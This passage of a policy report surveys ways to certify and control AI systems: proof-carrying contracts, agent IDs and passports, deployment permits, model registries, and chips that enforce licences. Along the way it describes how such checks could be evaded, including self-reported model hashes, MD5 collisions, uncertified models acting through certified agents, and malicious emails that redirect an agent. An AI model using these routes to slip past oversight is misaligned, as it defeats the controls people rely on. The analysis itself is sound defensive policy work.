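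For the dosing AI, *x* would contain the patient's weight and the limit per kilogram, and *y* would be the dose. If the patient weighs 60 kg and the limit is 2 mg per kilogram per hour, any dose up to 120 mg per hour complies, and checking this doesn't require knowing how the network chose the dose. The pump could check such a simple rule itself, without a proof. A proof is more useful when a rule refers to hundreds of conditions, or when an auditor needs to confirm later that the hospital followed it.

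Avni and colleagues pay particular attention to later audits. An independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer. The hospital then enters a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment fixes the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker, without revealing the proof. If a patient dies, the hospital has to produce the originals, and it can't substitute a more favorable answer.

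The framework has working implementations for tax calculations, compliance by self-driving vehicles, and transparency in recommendations. Tax is the most natural fit because tax law already consists largely of rules about numbers, and the inputs can come from signed documents. The vehicle implementation uses a logic for signals that change over time, which can express rules such as "stay below 50 km/h for the next ten seconds". Recommendations are harder because a proof can establish transparency only as the authority's formula defines it.

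Avni and colleagues' proofs do not cover free-form prose, whether the inputs are authentic or whether the rule is correct. So if the hospital's software fetches another patient's weight, the AI can supply a valid proof for a lethal dose. Requiring signed inputs would show who supplied the weight, but the nurse may still have weighed the wrong patient.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same idea to the actions of AI agents. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent proves that the action respects the contract.

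The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no proof exists and the booking fails. A malicious email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and this fails too. The Airlock does not need to detect the agent's bias or recognise the email as an attack, and it would also stop any other action that broke the contract. This is an advantage over trying to train an agent to resist every trick.

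But a formula can't determine whether a hotel is pleasant, so the family and the agency agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The contract treats these ratings as true. The proof shows only that the agent respected them, so a hotel with flattering photos could still pass. The contract therefore depends on a judge again, but both sides chose the model before either knew its ratings.

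### Who writes the policy

In Necula and Lee's original design, the designer of the receiving system writes the safety policy, rather than a central licensing authority. A bad policy endangers only the machines that use it, and other designers can choose a different one. Necula and Lee also suggested that a producer could propose a new policy, which the receiver would accept if it implied some basic notion of safety.

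The newer proposals give the policy's author more power. Ciliberto and colleagues let the two parties to a contract write the policy, so each can refuse terms it dislikes. Avni and colleagues have a named authority, such as a tax office, write it. Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards built into all sufficiently powerful hardware. Under their plan, a mistake in the policy would affect every such machine, and whoever controlled the policy could decide which programs anyone may run on them.

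Replacing the examiner with a proof checker would still have considerable benefits. The checker would apply the same published rule to every company, however rich, and no company could improve its chances by paying an examiner. During the June 2026 shutdown, a published formal rule would have let Anthropic check for itself whether its model complied. However, companies would have a stronger reason to influence the rule itself, for example by lobbying for requirements that their own products already meet. Few outsiders might notice, because formal rules are hard for most people to read.

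Someone also has to correct the policy when it turns out to be wrong. If the hospital tightened its dose limit, the old proofs would no longer match the policy, and the pump would reject the software the next time it checked. The hospital would not need a list of revoked certificates, but its patients might have no working pump until the developer supplied a new proof. A meta-contract could set a notice period and a voting procedure for such changes, but someone would first have to decide who gets a vote.

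## AI passports and access to networks

The hospital's pump can check a proof because it receives the whole program. A power company that gets a command over the internet can't inspect the AI that sent it, so it has to judge the sender by its credentials. Several proposals call such credentials AI passports, but they use the term differently. In some, a passport is documentation that travels with a model and describes how its developers built it. In others, it is an identity for a running agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, so that people can tell which agent did something and for whom. In the most ambitious proposals, it is a permit that a system must have to operate.

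### Documentation that travels with a model

*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents a record for medical AI and tests it on software that reads prostate scans. The record lists where the patient data came from, how the project anonymised them, and who outlined the tumours on the training images. It also gives those people's years of experience, because poor outlines can produce a poor model. It includes the processing steps, training settings, software versions and test scores as well. A tool collects most of this automatically while the developers work, and they add the intended use and known risks by hand.

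The trial was a proof of concept. The tool tracked the development of a model that outlines suspicious areas on scans from a collection covering more than 14,300 patients, and a website displayed the results in readable form. The tool doesn't yet monitor models in use. Kalokyri and colleagues say that the passport reduces manual work and builds trust, but they did not measure either. They also call the tool open source, although only project members could get the code when they published.

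*Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Product Passport, which does a similar job for heart failure tools. The sample passport covers a model that predicts whether a patient will die within a year. It lists the owner, the intended users, the input data and the computer the model runs on. It also includes a warning against using the model for children and a note that the model sometimes overestimates the danger to low-risk patients when one heart measurement is missing. A doctor could act on that note, which contains information that an overall accuracy score would not show.

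The main evidence for this design comes from a workshop in Lisbon, where 21 clinicians, technical experts and patient representatives answered live polls about what they wanted from a passport. Polling them was a sensible way to design the passport, but it doesn't show that doctors would read it or make better decisions with it.

In both passports, the developers describe their own model and no independent body has to examine it, so neither passport is a certificate. Sinaci and colleagues let the issuer add a digital signature, but this would show only who issued the document. Auditors could still use these records. For example, they include how the developers split their data, which might help auditors find the kind of overlap between training and test data that TÜV Austria found.

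### An identity for a running agent

Two copies of the same model can behave very differently if one has received malicious instructions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a separate ID for each instance, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID consists of a unique identifier and attributes such as the system's documentation and past incidents. An agent's ID can also link to the IDs of other agents it has started. If one agent launched hundreds of others to run a scam, an investigator could follow the links back to it.

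Anyone can copy an ID, so the company that runs the agent would sign the ID together with each output. If a fraudster attached the same ID to another agent's message, the signature would not match. But any edit, even removing a comma, invalidates the signature, so the method suits requests between machines better than text that people will revise.

Chan and colleagues stress that a verifiable ID can still be inaccurate, for example if a company signs an ID that links to outdated documentation. They note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes the model's risks and tests. They want the system's identifier to change whenever the underlying model changes, but the company itself would have to update it.

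In June 2026 the Estonian Government announced a simpler plan in *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Codes would let an agent act for a person or organisation with limited powers. The owner could let the agent look at data but not change them, or prepare payments up to a fixed amount, without giving it access to everything. Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains in *Built for Delegation* that the plan extends the country's existing system for delegating authority and, contrary to what some headlines implied, does not make agents legal persons.

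The plan has since shrunk. At first, only individuals will be able to register an agent, and only one each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The experts warned that the register could create security risks and fail to meet its goals, but the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*). The register would let authorities see on whose behalf an agent acts, which should help settle who is responsible for a disputed payment. A bank could not use it to judge how well the agent works. Unless the code is also tied to particular software, the owner could switch to a worse model and keep the same code.

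China announced its own scheme on 26 June, in a series of seven guiding technical documents numbered GB/Z 185-2026 (SESEC, 2026, *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an official explanation from July, describes the procedure. A registration service verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code, and issues credentials that the service can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they work together. The explanation mentions no safety test that an agent must pass to register.

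### A permit to operate

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a permit for a particular system to do a particular job in a particular place, which is a narrower scope than most audits have. The permit would cover the whole deployment, including the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it and the means of shutting it down.

Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and rules), effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. In safety-critical settings, every score must reach a threshold that regulators set for that use, so a high score in one area cannot make up for a low one in another. If the threshold were 70, a system that scored 65 on control would fail even if it scored 95 on everything else. Saparning also requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval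 to reach the threshold, so a score of 74 with an interval from 68 to 80 would also fail.

Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm. Read literally, its scoring rule would approve only systems that were dangerous enough, so higher scores presumably have to mean safer systems. Reversing the scale is easy, but it is much harder to say how an alignment score of 69 differs from one of 70. Nobody has tried the method on a real deployment.

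A system that passes gets a signed certificate stating its permitted scope, any conditions, the policy version, the expiry date and the revocation status. The certificate also contains a hash of the audit file. The hash will still match if the auditor invented the results, so Saparning is too optimistic in saying that it would expose fake audits.

### One request to a power grid

Suppose an agent manages a large battery connected to the power grid. At 18:05 it asks the grid operator's interface to let the battery discharge 8 megawatts. Its certificate allows up to 10 megawatts at that site until 31 March. The certificate follows Saparning's design but adds a hash of the model and the agent's public key, which the checks need.

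The agent signs the complete command, along with the time and a number it never reuses, so that nobody can record the command and resend it later. Chan and colleagues warn against signing only part of a request. If the signature didn't cover the amount, an attacker could change 8 megawatts to 80 and the signature would still be valid.

| Check | What the service does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
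| Signatures | Verifies the certificate with the certifier's public key, and the command with the agent's | Whether the certifier did its job, and whether someone has stolen a key |
| Model hash | Compares the hash in the certificate with the one that the agent's computer reports | Whether the report is true, and what instructions the model has received |
| Scope | Confirms that the site is correct and that 8 is no more than 10 | Whether discharging 8 megawatts is wise at 18:05 |
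| Expiry | Compares today's date with 31 March | Whether conditions have changed since the examination |
| Revocation | Looks up the certificate's current status | Faults that nobody has found or reported |

If every check succeeds, a certifier the service trusts has approved this model for this kind of command and has not withdrawn its approval. The checks also establish that someone with the agent's key sent exactly this command. The command could still do damage, for instance by overloading a local line while another is under repair. The grid operator therefore needs its own limits on what all senders can do, including certified ones.

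The hash check is the easiest to fool. The service can't open a file on another company's computer, so if the company reports the hash itself, it can install a new model and keep reporting the old model's hash. The name and certificate would stay the same while the behaviour changed. Attestation by the company's machine would make this much harder, but a hidden instruction in an email could still turn the agent against its owner, because it wouldn't need to change the model.

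If the certifier's server is down, the service can't check whether an agent has been revoked, so it must either refuse the command or accept it unchecked. Refusing could disable every certified battery at once, perhaps during a storm, when the grid needs them most. Accepting would let an attacker use a revoked agent's stolen key simply by blocking the connection to the server. One compromise is for the certifier to issue signed status reports that stay valid for, say, an hour. Human operators would take over once the last report expired.

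### Where a network can refuse

An internet provider can't easily make these checks. Most traffic is encrypted, so the provider can't read the command or tell whether a person or an AI sent it. The service itself, or a gateway in front of it, has to reject any request without valid credentials.

A power grid operator can control access fairly easily. Strangers have no legitimate reason to send the grid commands, so the operator can demand credentials from every sender, human or machine. Controlling access to a public website is harder, because the site has to admit people who have no credentials and an AI agent can use a browser as a person would. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, but Chan and colleagues point out that software has become better at passing them.

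They suggest milder pressure for most services. A website could limit agents without IDs to human speed and give agents with IDs faster access or extra functions. They would still admit agents without IDs, even to financial services, and they worry that people may otherwise have to accept the loss of privacy that IDs can bring. Slowing an agent down is a reasonable defence against spam or bulk purchases. It does little to protect a power grid, where one bad command may be enough to cause harm, so refusing agents without IDs makes more sense there.

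Refusing a request also stops only the agent that makes it. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. An uncertified model could work out when to discharge the battery and give its plan to a certified agent, which would send the command under its own name and pass every check in the table.

### Registries that customers enforce

Governments could also act on the companies that use AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers must enter each frontier model before deploying it. Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise regulatory markets, is a co-author. An entry would include the model's size, the computing power and data used in training, the security measures, and the results of any tests the developer had run. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard, so they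 could register a model that had done badly in its tests.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by restricting the market for unregistered models. Companies would have to confirm that any model they used that was powerful enough to need registration was on the register, and could be fined if they did not. Similarly, American pharmacies must already verify that a licensed practitioner prescribed a controlled drug before they dispense it. To make checking easy, each model would have a public identifier and a digital certificate, though most of its register entry would stay confidential. Developers who failed to register their models would also face fines.

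McKernon and colleagues expect this to work best between businesses, and think prosecuting individual chatbot users would waste public money. A phone maker that risked a large fine would insist on a guarantee from its AI supplier. This would spread enforcement across thousands of contracts, which is attractive if the government has few inspectors.

However, a customer who looks up a model's name learns only that somebody registered a model with that name. Developers would have to review their entries just twice a year, but Ball observed that they update their models almost weekly, so the phone maker could be using a model that differs considerably from the one in the register. The proposed logo for registered models might also mislead people, because many would take it for a safety mark. If a government later required safety tests, though, it could make passing them a condition of registration,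 and the same duty on customers would then keep untested models off the market.

### Website certificates as a precedent

Web browsers already check a website's credentials before loading it. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that has checked that the applicant controls that web address. The browser comes with a list of trusted authorities. If the certificate is invalid, the browser warns the user or blocks the page.

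Websites adopted certificates without a central enforcer. Chan and colleagues credit awareness of the security benefits and pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, also helped by automating the issuing of certificates, which was possible because a computer can test in seconds whether someone controls a web address. Nobody can examine a dosing AI that quickly, so safety certificates would be far slower and more expensive to issue. A website certificate also proves much less than a safety certificate would, since a swindler can get a valid one for a site they own.

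Because there are many certificate authorities, no single one can obstruct the whole web or charge whatever it likes. But browsers generally accept a certificate for any site from any authority on their list, so one careless authority endangers everybody, as the 2011 break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar showed. Authorities now record their certificates in public logs that allow additions but no deletions, and the major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. A bank can watch the logs for certificates for its sites that it never requested, which makes it hard to use a false certificate secretly for long, although the logs don't prevent one from being issued.

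Saparning would publish revocations of AI permits in similar logs. If the logs covered new permits too, a developer could spot a permit forged in its name, and researchers could see whether one certifier was approving suspiciously many systems, though not whether the certifier's tests were any good.

The schemes differ in how far they centralise the issuing. Estonia plans a single register, and in China registration services allocate codes centrally. Chan and colleagues would let either existing certificate authorities or a group of industry and civil society organisations vouch for the companies that run AI systems. People who run models on their own computers would open an account with an authority, and their software would send it a hash of each output to sign. The authority could require approved software to stop users from getting signatures for outputs that no AI had produced. That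 would prevent users from modifying their own tools, and slow approvals could leave them with outdated versions.

A more radical option is to issue signatures through a program on a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single organisation controls, so that an attacker could not take over the scheme by bribing or hacking one authority. Chan and colleagues consider the technology immature. It would also decentralise only the issuing of signatures, because somebody would still have to examine the AI system. A central issuer is probably better for a power grid, which has few operators and needs fast revocation. Ordinary shopping agents need a central issuer less, and a central register of everything they do would threaten privacy more.

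### If someone can forge the signatures

All these credentials depend on digital signatures that nobody can forge in practice. An attacker who broke the certifier's signature scheme could forge a certificate for any agent, and it would pass the grid operator's checks.

Building a permit system around one signature scheme would therefore be unwise, especially for grid equipment that may stay in service for decades. Operators would need a way to replace the scheme remotely, and would have to use it before an attacker could forge the update.

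Kalokyri and colleagues' passport identifies files with MD5, an old hash formula, even though researchers demonstrated in 2004 that two different files can have the same MD5 hash. MD5 still catches accidental changes, which may be enough for a research project. But in a permit system, a dishonest developer could prepare two models with matching hashes, submit the safe one for certification and deliver the other.

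If a signature scheme failed, certifiers would have to reissue every certificate that relied on it. Until then, services would struggle to tell genuine certificates from forgeries, since both would carry valid signatures. Dated public logs would help if the logs themselves were still secure, because a forged certificate would have no entry from before the failure.

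## Chips that run only certified systems

Gateways and registries can check an AI system only when it requests something from another organisation. Someone who has copied a model can run it on their own machines and never present a certificate. In June 2026 the US government could halt Fable 5 because one company controlled access to it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Supporters of hardware controls therefore want to build the check into the chip.

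*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes the view, like Russell, that chips are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. It points out that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML and a few others make the equipment that TSMC needs. If these companies built a rule into every new AI chip, it could eventually reach everyone who trains or runs a large model, including people who would never apply for a licence. The rule wouldn't affect most computing, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

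Even supporters expect such a rule to have gaps. It might not cover smuggled, older or foreign-made chips, or a dosing AI small enough to run on an ordinary processor. O'Gara and colleagues accept the last gap because they want to target the few companies that build frontier models. The rule would cover the hospital's system only if it ran on an advanced chip, as it might if its maker had built it on a large general-purpose model.

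### From signed firmware to expiring licences

The simplest hardware-enabled mechanisms use features that many chips already have, such as secure boot. At start-up, a small program fixed in the chip checks the digital signature on the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A manufacturer could add a firmware rule that blocks uncertified models, and owners could not simply delete it. Without that rule, a chip with secure boot will still run any model the owner loads.

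Nvidia's H100 chips already support confidential computing, which protects data and programs from the people who operate the computer. Attestation, a signed report of the software a computer has loaded, would show an inspector that a hospital had loaded an uncertified model, but it would not stop the chip from running the model.

The chip can be made to work only while it has a valid offline licence, which is a signed permission to run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that an ordinary "off" signal would be unreliable, because the chip might be in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. With expiring licences, the authority only has to stop issuing new ones, and the chip stops when its current licence runs out. Owners who keep their chips offline for security can still bring in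 a new licence on a storage device.

Chips could also carry lists of the other chips they may connect to. Training a frontier model can take more than 100,000 chips that exchange data at high speed. If each chip encrypted its output so that only chips on its list could read it, nobody could assemble a larger group without permission. A hospital with one or two chips would notice no difference. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) estimate very roughly that, without extra hardware, encrypting all this traffic would take 3% of an H100's computing power. The lists could prevent an unlicensed developer from training a very large model, but they would not show whether a model had a certificate.

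### One licence from issue to refusal

In Petrie's design, a licence adds to an allowance that the chip uses up as it works. Suppose the hospital's chip normally uses 100 units a day, where a unit is a fixed number of operations, and each licence adds 700.

| Day | What happens | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chip starts up and cannot yet do any work | 0 |
| 0 | The chip generates a random number, the hospital sends it to the licensing authority, and the authority signs a licence that works only with that number | 700 |
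| 5 | The chip has used 500 units | 200 |
| 5 | The hospital sends a new random number and gets a second licence | 900 |
| 12 | The chip has used another 700 units, and the authority refuses a third licence | 200 |
| 13 | Someone loads the second licence again, but the chip rejects it because the number does not match | 100 |
| 14 | The allowance runs out and the chip stops | 0 |

The refusal took two days to have an effect. If the authority had discovered a dangerous fault just after the renewal on day 5, the chip could have kept working for nine more days. An owner who ran it at a tenth of the normal rate could have made the allowance last 90 days. A licence tied to a secure clock would prevent this by expiring on a fixed date. Shorter licences would stop a dangerous system sooner, but they would give owners more work and less time to repair a broken connection to the authority.

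The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, the hospital would need a new licence before the dosing AI could restart, and its internet connection might still be down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency channels such as satellite links. A long licence would not help a chip that had just restarted, so the hospital would still need another way to set doses.

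A larger limitation is that this licence isn't specific to the dosing AI. It allows the chip to do 700 units of any work, and refusing it stops every program on the chip, safe or unsafe. To use the licence to check certification, the authority would have to ask, before each renewal, for evidence of what the chip had been running. Alternatively, the hardware could check the model itself.

### A second processor and thousands of off-switches

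Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could do this, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the secure processor, which could read, encrypt, sign or block them. An interlock would keep the AI chip from carrying out instructions that the secure processor had not approved. If sensors detected tampering with the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

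The rules would be in the secure processor's firmware, so officials could change them without replacing the chips. Under one possible rule, the chips would decrypt a model only if certain safeguards were in place. The maker of the dosing AI could encrypt its model so that only flexHEG chips could open it, then send it to hundreds of hospitals without worrying that one of them would remove the safeguards or that a thief would copy a usable file. But this rule would control only models that developers chose to encrypt. To keep out all uncertified models, the chips would have to reject every model not on an approved list.

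Petrie's later off-switch design is meant to be harder to defeat. Firmware-based mechanisms may have a single point of failure, so Petrie would spread thousands of small "security blocks" through the AI chip itself. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and would need its own licences. Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

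This makes a very strong lock, but the blocks check only licences, not whether a model is certified. Petrie deliberately leaves open how the authority would decide whom to license. To use the off-switches for certification, a regulator would probably have to combine them with something like flexHEG.

### Verifying a claim or blocking the work

FlexHEG hardware could either report what a chip has done or restrict what it can do. Suppose a developer needs a certificate for any training run above 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Three groups of chips have used 3 × 10²⁴, 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ operations to produce intermediate results. The secure processors send a signed operation count with each result, so the chips that combine the results can calculate that the run has used at least 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the threshold.

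If the hardware only verifies, it lets the developer finish and signs a statement of the total. The developer can break the rule but can't then produce a valid statement that it stayed below the limit. A regulator still has to ask for the statement and act if it is missing. If the hardware blocks violations, it combines the results only if the developer has a licence for the larger run.

Blocking is attractive where a regulator couldn't punish the developer, or where the damage would be too great to repair. Petrie and colleagues add that it can be better for privacy, because chips that enforce a rule don't need to report anything. The drawback is that a false alarm could stop the hospital's dosing AI, whereas a false alarm from a verification system only leads to questions. Automatic blocking is therefore easier to justify for very large training runs, which can usually wait a day, than for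 a system already treating patients.

For either purpose, the hardware needs something it can count or compare. A chip can easily recognise the certified dosing model by computing the file's hash and looking for it on a signed list. This requires no knowledge of medicine because the certifier has already examined the model. The chip would also reject a repaired version of the model until the certifier added the new hash. A list of banned models would be of little use, since any change to a banned file would give it a hash that was not on the list.

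A chip has no such shortcut for judging whether a new model is safe. It would need a specification of safety and some way to test the model against it, which is the same problem TÜV Austria's auditors face. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the hardware could require standard tests during large training runs, so that a developer couldn't skip a test and claim to have run it. But the secure processor would only confirm that the tests took place, and people would still have to choose the tests and the pass mark.

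Petrie and colleagues say that the hardware might have to run a large AI model to check compliance with more ambitious rules. Someone would then have to certify that model too. Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware would instead require a formal proof, but this works only for properties that someone has managed to specify.

Many of the concrete rules in these proposals limit quantities, such as the number of operations or connected chips. These limits may help decide which models need an examination, but they are a poor measure of safety in a particular use, because a small model that confuses pounds with kilograms would comply with all of them.

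### Recording the work without trusting the chips

All these mechanisms require people to trust the chip that does the checking, and rival governments may not trust it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, says that nobody has yet found a way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage. Cankaya's design therefore uses no chip that both sides have to trust, and governments could add it to existing data centres.

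Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may deploy an AI system until it is on an approved list, perhaps after standard tests. This is one of the draft's own examples, and it would cover systems that companies use only internally. An inspection would work as follows:

1. Simple devices called network taps record the data travelling between the AI servers and compute hashes of the records.
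2. The inspecting country receives signed hashes, while the owner of the data centre keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to load the matching data into separate machines that have no outside connection.
4. These machines repeat the computations and check whether the declared model really produces the recorded results. The inspectors receive only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

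The owner can't substitute more innocuous data in step 3, because the hashes would not match. Each country can also supply its own taps and checking machines and compare its results with the other country's.

Checking a sample of jobs costs less than checking them all. If inspectors repeated one job in every 1,000, a developer that ran 5,000 jobs on an unapproved model would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding every check (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007), while one that ran only 100 would have about a 90% chance of avoiding them. Sampling could be enough to enforce a treaty if a country needed many unapproved jobs to gain any advantage and would face severe consequences for being caught once. It is a poor way to protect patients, because one bad dose can kill and inspectors would discover it only afterwards.

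The taps would also produce some false alarms, since a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit could make a check fail, just as cheating could. If governments treated every failed check as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed them all, cheating would be easy. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate failures, and to test the system first to find out which errors are common.

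Cankaya hopes that installation would take weeks or months and cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. FlexHEG would probably take years longer because manufacturers would have to redesign their products. But Cankaya's faster approach requires physical security, including control over who enters the building, sensors for stray radio signals, and cable inspections. That may be acceptable for a few huge data centres, but not for every hospital with its own servers.

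### Privacy and control of the licence key

O'Gara and colleagues warn that if chips that inspect their owners' work are carelessly designed, they could help governments expand surveillance and suppress lawful activities. Petrie and colleagues reply that a flexHEG chip would never contact anyone without its owner's permission, and that the owner could review everything it sent. The chip could receive licences through a device that lets data in but not out. Its design and firmware would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden functions. Its reports could also contain very little, for example only that a model with a certain hash took fewer than a given number of operations to train.

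These are good answers to the fear that a regulator would read patient records or steal a company's model. They do less to protect the information in the licence requests. Under Petrie's metered design, an authority that signed every licence could learn roughly how heavily each owner was using its chips.

People may worry more about who can switch the chips off. To prevent any one government from doing this alone, designers would divide control among *n* parties and require signatures from at least *k* of them. Suppose five countries share control and three must sign each licence. One hostile country could not shut down everybody's chips, but three could by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing.

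Requiring all five signatures would have the opposite effect on new restrictions, because any country could veto stricter rules. A system would therefore need separate thresholds for renewing licences and for changing the rules. Petrie and colleagues would also allow the list of parties and the number of votes to change over time, so the first members would need to agree on how to admit others.

As a further safeguard for chip owners, Petrie and colleagues propose that the chips could always go back to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which might limit only the number of connected chips. Owners would then know the worst that any future committee could impose on them. But a chip under those basic rules would also run uncertified models, so certification could not be compulsory for anyone below the limit.

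Someone also has to protect the keys. A thief with a complete signing key could issue unlimited licences, while losing every copy of the key would eventually disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends backups in several places, shared control, and different keys for different batches of chips. The off-switch design fixes the matching public key permanently in the circuit. This stops an attacker from replacing it, but also prevents the authority from replacing it if the signing key is stolen.

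### What exists at the end of 2026

| Mechanism | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Accepts only signed firmware | In use |
| Confidential computing | Protects data and programs while they run | In use |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Verifies a chip's identity and location | In use |
| Limits on connected chips | Prevent large unapproved groups | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | Verifies or blocks work under changeable rules | Early prototype under way in August 2024 |
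| Embedded off-switches | Stop a chip without a current licence | Paper design |
| Network taps with recomputation | Check samples of past work | Working draft |

The flexHEG prototype was to use off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, and Petrie and colleagues did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Companies have used one flexHEG component, the tamper-resistant enclosure, for over 20 years to protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys. But AI chips give off far more heat than these processors, and an overly sensitive sensor could destroy an expensive chip by mistake.

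Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these chips can be built, but don't know whether it would withstand a hostile government with physical access. Cankaya is more pessimistic and expects that guards or cameras will be necessary for the foreseeable future. This disagreement matters a lot for certification because sealed chips that resist tampering on their own could enforce the rule on any buyer, while chips that need guards can be controlled only in places that admit inspectors.

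The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would take the simpler step of requiring companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, an advocacy group that supports it. As drafted, the bill allowed companies to verify location through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains.

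The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A later announcement by the company supports Foster's account, at least for some form of tracking. Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). US officials will be able to audit the results.

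On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last legislator whose approval was needed. The text appeared on 8 December and draws on the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill, which was not yet law, included new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within days.

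A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Neither the licences nor the tracking rules would require a chip to check whether the model it runs has a certificate.

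## The case against compulsory certification

Some people would object to a chip that checks for certificates even if it worked perfectly, because they don't want the law to require certificates. Few of them oppose every kind of approval. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, comes close, arguing that approval by officials has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. Most critics object more narrowly to requiring government permission for general-purpose models. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that models are information products, more like software or publishing than drugs. That argument leaves room for examining the dosing AI, which does more than provide information because it pumps a drug into a patient.

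Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give a better reason for treating the two differently. They describe the conditions that make approval workable for medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule. It knows most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials show how often it does. Companies also find it hard to test or sell a new drug in secret. The dosing AI fits these conditions fairly well, because hospitals can count overdoses and the maker has to sell to them openly. A frontier model fits them badly, because many people may modify it and nobody may have imagined some of its dangers. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for such models, but they think regulators would first need better tests and a clearer view of what developers do.

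### The advantage to large companies

Much of the cost of certification does not depend on the company's size. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies, which put the average cost of getting a moderate-risk device past the FDA at $24 million. That is 0.24% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 80% for one that earns $30 million.

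Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects the same in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of approval, but a startup might never enter the market. Meeting the requirements would also make companies' products more alike, leaving them fewer ways to compete. Lyons thinks it should not have surprised economists that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but accepts that Altman's concern about safety is genuine. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* compares a licence to a "golden ticket" that other companies can't get.

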